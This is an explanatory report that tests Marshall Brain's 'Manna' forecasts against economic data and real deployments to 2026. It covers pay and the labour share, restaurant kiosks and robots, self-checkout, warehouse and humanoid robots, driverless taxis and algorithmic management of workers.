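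The three economists compared states to find out why. After 2020, pay at the bottom rose more where workers were scarcer, and the gains went mainly to young people without degrees who changed employers. State minimum wages had also gone up, but low pay rose quickly even in states that had not changed theirs. In their interpretation, a worker who can easily find another job is harder to underpay, so low-wage employers lost some of their power over pay. The same reasoning applies in *Manna*, where pay collapses because workers have no other employer to turn to.

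The gains appear to have mostly lasted, though the narrowing has probably stopped. In early 2020, ordinary workers in leisure and hospitality, which includes restaurants and hotels, earned about 62 percent of the average hourly pay for such workers across private industry. In October 2026 they earned $21.40 an hour, or 65 percent of the $32.75 average. Their pay had risen 4.6 percent in a year, compared with 3.3 percent for all such workers and 2.9 percent for those in retail.

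However, a sector's average pay can rise simply because its lowest-paid staff leave. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta avoids this problem by comparing the same people's pay a year apart. Its figures showed that by mid-2025 the lowest-paid quarter of workers were getting smaller percentage raises than the highest-paid quarter. Prices were rising by 3.7 percent a year in late 2026, according to Rainey, while average hourly pay rose by 3 percent. Most workers' pay was therefore falling after inflation.

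### The owners' share

The official figures support the ownership claim better than the claims about lost jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in the mid-2010s and just under 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. So workers' pay has grown more slowly than the value of what they produce, as Brain said it would.

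Economists have argued for years about why labour's share of income has fallen. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), attributed about half of the worldwide decline to cheaper equipment, which encouraged firms to replace workers with machines. Their result depends on firms being able to do this easily, and many other estimates suggest they can't. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), traced at least half of the change in pay differences between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016 to automation of the tasks those groups used to do. But one of their main signs of automation in an industry was an unusual fall in its labour share, so their method could attribute a fall to automation when something else caused it.

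Autor, Dorn and three co-authors proposed one such cause in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). They found that the labour share had changed little at the typical firm, but sales had moved toward very large firms that pay out a small part of their revenue in wages. This shift lowers the national share even if no firm replaces any workers. The explanation overlaps with automation, since a firm may have become large because it automated well. Tax also matters, because some business owners who once paid themselves salaries now take the same money as profit, which lowers the measured labour share without making any worker poorer. Automation probably explains some of the decline, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

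Wealth has become more concentrated too. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1 percent of households held a little over a quarter of household wealth around 2000 and nearly a third in 2025. The poorer half held about 2.5 percent in 2025. Rising share prices account for much of the increase at the top, but shares can rise because interest rates fall or because investors overestimate future profits. The richest fifth's share of income, the measure Brain used, has risen much less than he expected and was about 52 percent in the early 2020s, according to the Census Bureau. But that figure excludes profits from selling shares and property, so it misses much of what owners gained.

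### Other things that changed

Online shopping, the main complication in the retail figures, grew from under 2 percent of American retail sales in 2003 to about 16 percent in 2025. A website replaces cashiers, as a self-checkout machine does, but people still have to pack and deliver the orders. Warehouses and courier firms employed a little over 1 million people in 2003 and 2.9 million in October 2026. Some of the work that shops lost therefore moved to other employers, so counting only retail jobs overstates how much of it disappeared.

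Minimum wages can distort the evidence in both directions. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but many states have set much higher ones, and California set $20 for large fast-food chains in 2024. A higher minimum raises low pay even where workers are plentiful, so rising pay doesn't always mean that employers are short of staff. It also gives employers more reason to buy machines instead of hiring workers.

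Immigration affects the number of both workers and customers. People born abroad made up about 14 percent of the labour force in 2003 and 19 percent in October 2026. Restaurants could expand partly because more people were available to work in them. When fewer immigrants arrive, as in the first year of the pandemic, employers compete harder for workers already in the country, and low wages tend to rise for reasons unrelated to machines.

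The pandemic cut average food-service employment by 2.2 million in 2020, far more than any machine has. By 2023 employment was above its pre-pandemic level, so employers had still needed the workers. The drop from 2019 to 2020, viewed alone, could have been mistaken for Brain's forecast coming true ten years early.

Ageing lowers the overall employment rate, but it also creates jobs, because older people need care. By the bureau's first estimate, American employers added a net 885,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, about 519,000 of them in health care and social assistance. These jobs do replace work lost elsewhere, and many of them, such as home care, don't require a degree. But the country would have needed more carers even without automation, so these jobs are weak evidence for the common argument that automation itself creates the jobs that replace the ones it destroys.

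### Losses that growth can hide

Total employment can rise even as machines displace a lot of work. Suppose a chain has 100 restaurants with 20 workers each, and new machines let it run each one with 18. The machines have replaced the work of 200 people. If the chain then grows to 125 restaurants, it employs 2,250 people, 12.5 percent more than before, and the official count shows only that increase. Without the machines, the same 125 restaurants would have employed 2,500, though the chain might not have opened so many. Fast food's 56 percent growth is consistent with some displacement of this kind.

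Total retail employment can hide losses in particular jobs and kinds of shop. Deming and his colleagues found that employment in retail sales jobs fell by about a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping, while the industry's total barely changed. In November 2026 alone, shops selling sporting goods, books, hobby supplies and similar things lost 17,000 jobs, but general stores gained 10,000 and electronics and appliance shops 5,000, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported little change in retail.

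The counts also give every job the same weight, regardless of hours or pay. In October 2026, ordinary workers in leisure and hospitality averaged 24.1 hours and $516 a week, while those in manufacturing averaged $1,272 a week. If a machinist loses a factory job and finds one in a restaurant, the total number of jobs stays the same, but the machinist's pay may fall by more than half. The industry counts include each job a person holds, so someone who replaces one full-time job with two part-time ones adds to the total.

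Job totals also don't show whether the people who lose work are the ones who get the new jobs. If a bookshop lays off a 55-year-old assistant and a warehouse across the state hires a 22-year-old, total employment stays the same, even if the assistant never works again.

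## Robots, kiosks and driverless vehicles in service work

Between 2003 and 2026, restaurants, shops and warehouses installed many machines, but few took over anyone's whole job. Ordering kiosks and self-checkouts spread furthest, and both hand a task to the customer. Robots that cook or carry things have done best where every object is in a known place. Driverless taxis come closest to what Brain and Grey predicted, because they do almost everything a driver does. In late 2026, though, they still carried a small share of passengers.

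### Ordering kiosks

Ashenfelter and Jurajda's *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2021) found that McDonald's had touch-screen kiosks in a fifth of its American restaurants in 2017 and in nearly three-quarters by 2019. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's, responded to the kiosks in 2016 with "I told you so", according to a CNN report on KRDO. He had warned that a much higher minimum wage would force restaurants to replace staff with machines. The company answered that it would move cashiers to other work, such as bringing food to tables, according to Business Insider's *McDonald's shoots down fears it is planning to replace cashiers with kiosks*, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Panera Bread, a bakery-café chain that adopted kiosks in 2014, provides stronger evidence because it reported a result it had little reason to advertise to investors. It told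 them in 2015 that digital ordering had reduced the labour of taking orders but increased labour hours overall, according to Fast Casual.

CNN's 2024 report suggests this happens because a kiosk offers every customer a milkshake or fries, which a cashier facing a queue of 40 people may not bother to do. Orders get bigger, and the kitchen has more to cook. Slashdot's *Do Self-Service Kiosks Actually Increase Employment at Fast-Food Restaurants?*, which excerpts the report, adds that restaurants moved cashiers to cooking, carrying food and looking after the dining area. An analyst in the same report, quoted in Newser's *Fast-Food Kiosks Didn't Usher in the Future Some Feared*, said the saved labour often went into mobile and delivery orders. But researchers at Temple University found that kiosk customers with a long line behind them felt hurried and ordered less.

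Quick-service restaurants employed about 3 percent more people in 2024 than before the pandemic. Automation may have eliminated some jobs despite this growth, but it did not cause the mass replacement of workers that Rensi had in mind.

### Eatsa

In 2015, Andrew McAfee, whose TEDx talk had blamed machines for missing jobs, thought he had seen the future of restaurants at Eatsa in San Francisco. Customers ordered quinoa bowls on a tablet and collected them from a cubbyhole that displayed their name, while five or six cooks worked out of sight. In *Automated, but Not Antisocial* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2015), he doubted that most diners valued talking to waiters and expected the model to "expand widely" within a few years, to cafés, fast-food outlets and even some good table-service restaurants.

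Eatsa opened seven restaurants and closed five of them in October 2017. The company said it had grown too quickly (Maze, 2017, *Eatsa closes all but 2 locations*). A spokeswoman told Restaurant Business that the harder problem was "getting the food product right" (*High-tech Eatsa closes majority of its units*). The last branch shut in February 2019, and by July the landlord was demanding more than $24,000 in back rent (SFist, 2019).

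Eatsa's ordering system stayed in use after the restaurants closed. The company renamed itself Brightloom and licensed its software and pickup shelves to other chains, and Pizza Hut began a trial of a similar system, according to AgFunderNews. McAfee was wrong about the restaurant but partly right about cubbyhole pickup, since a great many people now order lunch on a phone and take it from a shelf. Eatsa had automated the cheap part of the business. It still had to pay for cooks, rent and ingredients, and sell food that people wanted every day, so its failure isn't good evidence that diners missed the waiters.

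### Robots in the kitchen

Several start-ups went further and automated some of the cooking.

| Business | What the machine did | What people still did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zume, pizza | Spread sauce and moved pizzas into ovens | Added toppings, delivered | Stopped making pizza in January 2020 |
| Creator, burgers | Sliced buns, ground and cooked the meat | Loaded ingredients, served | Closed |
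| Spyce, hot bowls | Cooked in rotating woks | Prepared ingredients, added garnishes | Sweetgreen bought it in 2021 and closed its restaurants |
| Cafe X, coffee | Made and handed over drinks | Restocked, helped customers | Closed its San Francisco sites by January 2020, except at the airport |

Creator began as Momentum Machines, whose co-founder said in 2012 that its burger machine was not meant to make employees more efficient but to "completely obviate them". When the restaurant opened in 2018, it had staff on the floor. Ordinary restaurants also fail quite often, so these closures don't prove that the machines were bad. AACS's *Kitchen Nightmares* (2020), an account of the San Francisco closures, attributes Eatsa's closure to rent.

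Sweetgreen, a salad chain, put Spyce's engineers to work on machines for its own restaurants, The Spoon reported, and in 2023 opened a branch where a conveyor carries bowls under tubes that drop in measured ingredients. Sweetgreen said the machine saved labour worth about 7 percent of sales. A typical branch sold about $2.9 million a year, so the saving would be about $200,000 a year, and a $500,000 machine would pay for itself in two and a half years, before repairs. That makes it a respectable investment, and it does replace work, but people still wash and chop the vegetables. Salad also suits the machine unusually well because the ingredients don't need to be turned over or checked to see if they are done. In late 2025 Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce for about $186 million while continuing to use its machines.

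Flippy, a robotic arm from Miso Robotics, began turning burgers at a Californian restaurant in 2018, but the restaurant took it out of service within days because the people around it could not keep up. Miso then moved it to the fry station, where baskets always hang in the same place. White Castle, a burger chain, said in 2022 that it would put the arm in 100 restaurants, but two years later Miso was still well short of that. Renting one cost about $3,000 a month, as much as 200 hours of work at $15 an hour. To break even, a restaurant had to save nearly seven hours of labour a day at one station, but the person who minds the fryer usually also bags the fries and fills in elsewhere.

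Voice ordering at the drive-through looked easier to automate because it needs no robotic arm. McDonald's tested an IBM system at about 100 restaurants and ended the trial in 2024, after customers posted videos of its mistakes. Presto Automation, which sold a similar system to other chains, disclosed in 2023 that off-site workers in places such as the Philippines were helping with most orders. Taco Bell had voice ordering in more than 500 restaurants by August 2025, when its technology chief said the chain was rethinking where to use it. Speech software has improved quickly since those trials, so the errors are a poor guide to what chains will install next. Other drive-through work will change more slowly. The worker wearing the headset often takes payment, pours drinks and hands over the bag while listening, so a system that only takes orders frees just part of that worker's time.

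### California's $20 wage

California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. Machines take longer to recover their cost when wages are low, so higher wages should speed up automation. If that happened quickly, Californian restaurants should have bought more machines and employed fewer people than restaurants elsewhere.

Economists disagree about how California's fast food minimum wage affected employment. In *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimated a loss of 18,000 jobs, or roughly 3 percent, after a year. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) revised this estimate in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, using a second set of payroll records. Compared with what they would have expected without the law, employment after one year was 3 percent lower in one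 set of records and 1.5 percent lower in the other. After two years, it was about 3.5 percent lower in both.

Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, found almost no job loss. He estimated that the law raised fast-food pay by about 7 percent, much less than the 25 percent rise in the minimum, partly because many workers already earned more than $16. In a conventional comparison with other states, employment fell 0.19 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, a total loss of about 1.3 percent of jobs. When he gave more weight to places whose earlier trend matched California's, employment fell only 0.04 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, a total loss of about 0.3 percent. So the dispute is largely about how Californian fast food would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California,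 Berkeley, also found no job loss, with pay up 11 percent and prices up 1.5 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

None of these estimates includes a count of machines, and a restaurant can employ fewer people because it bought kiosks, shortened its hours or lost customers. According to a CalMatters column (2026), Stephen Owen, an economics lecturer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a team of undergraduates visited more than 100 outlets and reported shorter hours for staff and more kiosks, ordering apps and AI drive-throughs. The head of a kiosk company told Food On Demand that demand was "off the charts", but kiosk sellers have a commercial interest in saying so. Visits to Californian restaurants can't show whether the law was responsible, and CNN (2024) reported that chains had been automating for some time in states where the minimum wage had not risen.

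Ashenfelter and Jurajda ran the most direct test, using earlier wage rises. American states and cities raised their minimum wages hundreds of times during the 2010s, mostly after 2015, and the two economists found no link between these increases and how soon local McDonald's restaurants got kiosks. The result is convincing about local wages but doesn't rule out a national effect, because a company putting kiosks into nearly every branch may be reacting to wages across the country. Kiosks that increase sales are also worth buying at any wage.

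Raising prices was a simpler way for McDonald's to deal with higher wages. Ashenfelter and Jurajda found that its restaurants passed on all or nearly all of the extra cost in the price of a Big Mac. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* that the price of eating out in California rose 3.3 to 3.6 percent more than in comparable cities, though they suspect changes in how restaurants prepared food played some part.

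Dube also noticed that far fewer workers left their jobs after the raise. This saves employers the cost of hiring and training replacements, so they have less reason to automate. By the most pessimistic of these estimates, a 25 percent rise in the minimum wage eliminated about one fast-food job in 29 over two years, from all causes combined. Higher labour costs may well speed up automation, but the effect over two years was small.

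### Self-checkout and cashierless shops

Supermarkets have used self-checkout for more than twenty years, which makes it one of the most successful machines in service work, but some retailers have cut back on it. In 2024 Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed it from about 12,000 shops, and Target limited it to customers with ten items or fewer at most of its branches. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, removed it from nearly all its shops in 2023, saying that customers preferred to deal with people.

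Theft was the main reason at Dollar General. Cashiers watch the goods as they scan them, and that supervision is lost when customers do the scanning. The criminologist Adrian Beck surveyed large retailers in 2022 and concluded that self-checkout accounted for as much as 23 percent of their unexplained stock losses, some of it from honest mistakes.

Small losses from theft and errors can cancel what a shop saves on wages with self-checkout. Suppose one attendant with six machines replaces three cashiers, and each worker earns $15 an hour. The shop saves $30 an hour in wages. If customers put $1,500 of goods through the machines in an hour, an extra 2 percent in theft and errors costs the shop the same $30. Only shops with little theft will keep the machines, so whether self-checkout is a good investment can vary from town to town.

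Amazon tried to eliminate the checkout at Amazon Go, which opened to the public in Seattle in January 2018. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what customers took, and Amazon charged them as they left. Brain had expected fully automated shops in about 2020. Amazon automated payment about two years earlier, but the shops still employed people to stock shelves, prepare food and check the age of anyone buying alcohol. Amazon also paid staff in India to review recordings of purchases. It disputed a report that they had checked most sales, and said their main job was to label examples for training the software.

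In 2024 Amazon removed the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets and offered customers trolleys with scanners instead. In January 2026 it announced that it would close its remaining Go and Fresh shops. It still licenses the technology to stadiums, hospitals and airports, where people buy a few items in a hurry and shorter queues justify the expense.

### Warehouses

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves of goods to workers, for $775 million in 2012. Amazon had about 88,000 employees at the end of that year and 1.6 million at the end of 2021. For nearly a decade, it automated heavily while also being one of the fastest-growing employers in the world, because its sales grew faster than its labour savings. Since 2021 its workforce has stayed around 1.55 million while sales have continued to grow, and in 2025 it installed its millionth robot.

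Amazon's plans give more reason for concern than its record does. In October 2025 the New York Times, citing company documents, reported that Amazon's robotics team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, while selling about twice as many goods. A new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already employed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without robots. Amazon replied that the documents gave one team's view and that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holidays.

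Amazon could carry out such a plan without laying anyone off, because warehouse workers leave so often that it can shrink its staff by hiring less. No survey would then record a displaced worker. The plan would hurt people who would otherwise have taken these jobs, including shop assistants whose employers lost business to Amazon. Warehouses and courier firms have been an important source of work for people without degrees, and if the plans come true, this case will support the thesis more than any other here.

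Other warehouse robots do useful work on a much smaller scale. Stretch, a wheeled machine from Boston Dynamics with one arm and a set of suction cups, unloads boxes from trailers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) puts the fleet's current pace at about 800,000 boxes a week. If a person can unload 400 an hour, which is only a rough guess, the fleet does 2,000 hours of labour a week, or 50 full-time jobs across all of the company's customers.

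### Baxter and the humanoids

Baxter, the robot at the centre of Grey's video, sold poorly. Its springy joints made it safe to stand next to but imprecise, so it did poorly at work that required placing parts exactly. Rethink Robotics followed it with Sawyer, a more accurate one-armed model, but ran short of money when a sale of the company fell through, and closed in October 2018. Hahn, a German group, bought its patents and designs. Universal Robots, a Danish firm, sold tens of thousands of cheap arms that were less approachable but more precise. Grey was right that inexpensive, easily programmed robots would sell, but most went to factories rather than the service jobs on his list.

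Humanoid robots are the current candidate for a general-purpose machine, and makers now ship them in large numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three conflicting counts for the first half of 2026. Two research firms counted 19,100 and 22,000 shipped worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. One of the firms, Counterpoint Research, put worldwide shipments for the first nine months of the year above 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

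More than 60 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and another 19 percent guided visitors or helped shoppers, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 machines. Even those may be in use only on a trial basis. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder of a Chinese robotics company as estimating that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand were doing real work.

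The ledger also lists some of the best-documented robot jobs and plans in North America. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot, and its rival Apptronik makes Apollo.

| Site | Robots | Work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXO warehouse, Georgia | 3 Digits | Moving plastic boxes to conveyors | Paid work since 2024, over 100,000 boxes moved |
| Schaeffler factories, US | 3 Digits (8 by Agility's count) | Factory work | In use |
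| Toyota factory, Canada | 7 Digits under contract | Factory work | 3 being installed in April |
| GXO warehouses, North America | Up to 1,000 Apollos | Various warehouse tasks | Planned from late 2027, with conditions |

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes the Georgia robots lifting boxes from wheeled robots that bring them to the same spot. A person moving two boxes a minute, 40 hours a week, would move 100,000 in about 21 weeks. Three robots took more than a year, though neither company has published how many hours they ran.

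Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its largest order covers 1,000 robots for three years at more than $300 million, or about $100,000 per robot per year. If a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour with benefits, each robot must do 4,000 hours of human work a year to break even, or two full-time jobs. A machine could do that by working day and night at close to human speed. In tests, Apollo has reached 96 percent of the human rate at tasks such as gathering the parts of a kit, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Nobody publishes how often the robots need help, which affects the payback more than their price does.

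The chief executive of GXO, a logistics company with about 150,000 employees, has said that its humanoids have not yet earned back their cost and that he expects them to in a couple of years. The plan for 1,000 Apollos depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Humanoids had therefore replaced very few workers by the end of 2026. Shipments roughly quadrupled in a year, however, so that could change by or soon after 2030, Brain's date for robots in restaurants.

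### Driverless taxis and trucks

Forecasts about driving were bolder than those about any other service job. In 2016 Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2017 that American drivers could eventually lose 25,000 jobs a month. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

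Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its fleet had 4,488 cars, so each gave about 16 rides a day. A full-time driver who completes two rides an hour gives 80 a week, so Waymo was doing the work of about 6,000 drivers. By comparison, Uber handles around 40 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide.

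By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned Sataua that the software keeps changing, so older miles are weaker evidence about today's cars. Still, on ordinary streets the cars probably meet Grey's standard, which was that they should be better than people.

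Waymo's driverless cars had more trouble with roadworks. On 5 November three of them drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another later tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

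Two recalls of the whole fleet followed. One concerned incidents in closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The temporary remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. If a human driver made these mistakes, the problem would be limited to that driver, but when software makes them, a regulator can take every car off the road at once, leaving an employer who depends on the machines with no other staff to send.

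Driverless taxis also need people. Workers clean, charge and repair them, and remote staff advise a car when its software can't handle a situation. Waymo told the US Senate in early 2026 that it had about 70 such advisers on duty at any moment for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Many kitchen robots failed because they needed too much upkeep and supervision, but at Waymo's ratio supervision adds little to the cost of a ride.

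Driverless trucks are further behind. Several companies that promised driverless freight in the 2010s closed or gave up, and Waymo suspended its trucking program in 2023. Aurora began regular driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. It aimed to have about 200 trucks running without an observer by the end of 2026.

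Many truck drivers also do work that a driverless truck would not, such as loading, securing cargo and backing into crowded yards. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at real risk, far fewer than the millions in most forecasts. He expected new local jobs at each end of the motorway journey. But the threatened jobs included some of the best paid in the industry, and the local ones often paid badly, so a driver could stay in work and still earn much less.

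Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found in *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018) that Uber's arrival in American cities didn't reduce the number of employed taxi drivers, but cut their earnings by about 10 percent. Driverless taxis could lower pay in the same way if they charged less than human drivers. In spring 2025, Waymo was not yet doing so in San Francisco, where the price-comparison company Obi found that its average ride cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber.

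## Software that directs and dismisses workers

By 2026 employers were using software for nearly everything Manna does in Brain's story, though rarely in a single product. Unlike employers in the story, they did not routinely exchange records of how fast or punctual each worker was.

The table compares Manna with five real systems. Drivosity is an app that scores pizza delivery drivers.

| Manna's function | Scheduling software | Burger King headset | Amazon warehouses | Uber | Drivosity |
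|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules staff from sales data | Yes | Planned | Yes, from forecast orders | No, drivers choose their hours | No |
| Gives step-by-step instructions | No | Recipes, on request | Yes, on screens and scanners | One trip at a time | No |
| Times work against a target | No | None known | Yes | No | Times walks to and from the car |
| Calls staff in at short notice | Helps managers do it | Suggests replacements | Compulsory overtime in busy periods | Offers higher fares | No |
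| Dismisses workers | No | No | Has generated dismissals that managers could override | Closes accounts, with some human review | Low scorers can be locked out |
| Shares records with other employers | None known | None known | None known | Serious assaults only | None known |

### Schedules and call-ins

Scheduling software predicts how many customers will come in at each time of day, mostly from past sales, and suggests how many staff to roster. In 2014 The New York Times described a Starbucks barista whose software-generated schedule had her finish at 11 one night and start again at 4 the next morning. Starbucks promised to end such shifts.

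Call-ins are also common, though a manager usually makes them. NWLC's *Collateral Damage* (2025) describes managers who extend service workers' shifts on busy days and send workers home on slow ones, sometimes after the workers have spent more on travel and child care than they earned. Starbucks's AI assistant helps managers fill staffing gaps, according to Fortune (2025). The Shift Project's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026) reports that 59 percent of service workers surveyed between 2023 and 2025 regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and 26 percent worked on-call shifts.

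Workers with unpredictable schedules are more likely to go hungry. Soon's *How steeply does hardship rise with schedule unpredictability?* summarises a 2021 study by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. After adjusting for wages, income and hours, they found that the predicted chance of going hungry was 23 percent for workers with the most predictable schedules and 50 percent for those with the least. This doesn't prove that schedules cause hunger, because people already in trouble may have to take the worst jobs.

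In *Manna*, the company profits from calling people in and sending them home. An experiment at the clothing chain Gap suggests that this practice can also cost a company money. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), by Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues, reports that productivity rose by about 5 percent in the 19 of 28 stores randomly chosen to give staff steadier hours. Restaurants might gain less, because experienced sales staff probably matter more in a clothes shop than in a burger restaurant.

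### Instructions by headset

Warehouses were using headsets much like Manna's before Brain wrote the story. In voice-directed picking, a synthesized voice gives the worker a shelf location. The worker walks there, reads out a number posted on the shelf to show it is the right one, hears how many items to take, and confirms the pick. The method works well because pickers repeat the same few steps all day.

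Burger King's assistant, Patty, is used in fast-food restaurants, as Manna is, but does much less. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reported that the company was testing Patty in 500 American restaurants. Patty recites recipes when workers ask, warns the manager when a drink machine runs low, and passes on complaints from customers who scan a code to report a dirty bathroom. Unlike Manna, it doesn't hand out tasks one at a time or wait for a worker to say "OK".

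It can also count how often staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". *RBI Reaffirms Growth Algorithm* (2026), an investor release from Burger King's owner, Restaurant Brands International, does not mention this and describes the wider product, BK Assistant, as providing guidelines, stock management and "compliance tracking". On the same day, the owner's chairman, Patrick Doyle, told investors that the tool checked whether staff were being friendly and called it "a game changer", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026). Burger King told Durbin that the aim was "not about scoring individuals". That may be true, but the company could easily add individual scores because each worker wears a headset. Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, described a rival system, Riley, used at KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen, that already gave managers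 individual scores for how often staff offered larger orders.

Burger King's plans for the headset are unclear. BNN Bloomberg reported that the company meant to launch Patty in all its US restaurants by the end of 2026, but a spokesperson quoted in Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* promised only the web and app version by then, with the voice still being tested.

### Timing and dismissal

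Amazon's warehouse system came closest to Manna's automatic firing. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, an Amazon lawyer wrote that the software tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the software, and it later counted idle time less strictly.

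Drivosity rates each delivery from 0 to 100 on speed, braking, cornering and acceleration. Drivers can lose points for braking hard to avoid a crash. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) cites Corrin Kearney, a driver captain at a Domino's in Texas, who said that managers write up drivers who score below 85 and that the system eventually locks them out. Kearney thinks the scores are unfair but has to write up colleagues anyway, with little say in the discipline. This is one worker's account, and neither company responded to it.

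In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court examined a similar arrangement at Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that in some of them the human review was little more than symbolic. Uber drivers can still refuse a trip or stay at home, which Manna's workers can't do for long.

### How common it is

*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, summarises an OECD survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries. Ninety percent of American managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These tools include ones that only record working time, so the 90 percent figure doesn't mean that nine in ten American firms have anything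 like Manna. Across all six countries, 14 percent of managers reported tools for punishing poor performance and 23 percent tools for rewarding good work.

American workers report less automated management. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 of them for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. About 40 percent said that software set their schedules or tasks at least some of the time. Brain imagined Manna managing half of all workers, but only 16 percent of those surveyed said software always set their schedules, and 15 percent said it always set their tasks. In the story, a headset also marks its wearer as a minimum-wage worker, but Hertel-Fernandez found similar levels of automated management among high and low earners. The difference by race was larger. Automated schedules were reported by 52 percent of Black workers and 30 percent of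 white workers, largely because the two groups work in different occupations and industries.

### Speed, injuries and performance

Hertel-Fernandez also asked workers about safety. Of those monitored all the time by productivity software, 46 percent said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15 percent of those never monitored by it. After he adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces, 9.6 percent of the first group and 5.2 percent of the second had been injured in the past year. Only about 90 people in the survey reported an injury, so the size of that gap is uncertain, and the gap may exist because dangerous workplaces monitor workers more. He found no such link where workers thought the monitoring was meant to protect them or improve their work.

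Amazon's warehouses have had more injuries than comparable ones, but the cause is in dispute. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's own researchers had linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon said it had later found the analysis invalid. Washington State inspectors cited the company for making people work at unsafe speeds, but a judge overturned the citations.

Brain's claim that worker performance would nearly double looks greatly exaggerated. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of monitored workers, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, found no overall improvement in performance and slightly more stress. Monitoring can raise revenue in particular settings, however. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, mostly because waiters sold more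 rather than stole less.

### The managers

Restaurants haven't cut their managers the way Burger-G did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of first-line supervisors in food service, which includes many shift leaders, rose from roughly 700,000 in 2003 to about 1.2 million in 2023, faster than overall restaurant employment. PYMNTS's *Burger King AI Assistant Frees Managers From Back-Office Tasks* reports that Burger King's digital chief expects BK Assistant to save managers time in the office. In July 2026 the chain added a new restaurant manager role to improve customer service, according to QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026).

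In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, and 32 percent said they now needed more social skills, such as resolving conflicts. But the survey could reach only people who still had management jobs, so it would have missed anyone the software had replaced.

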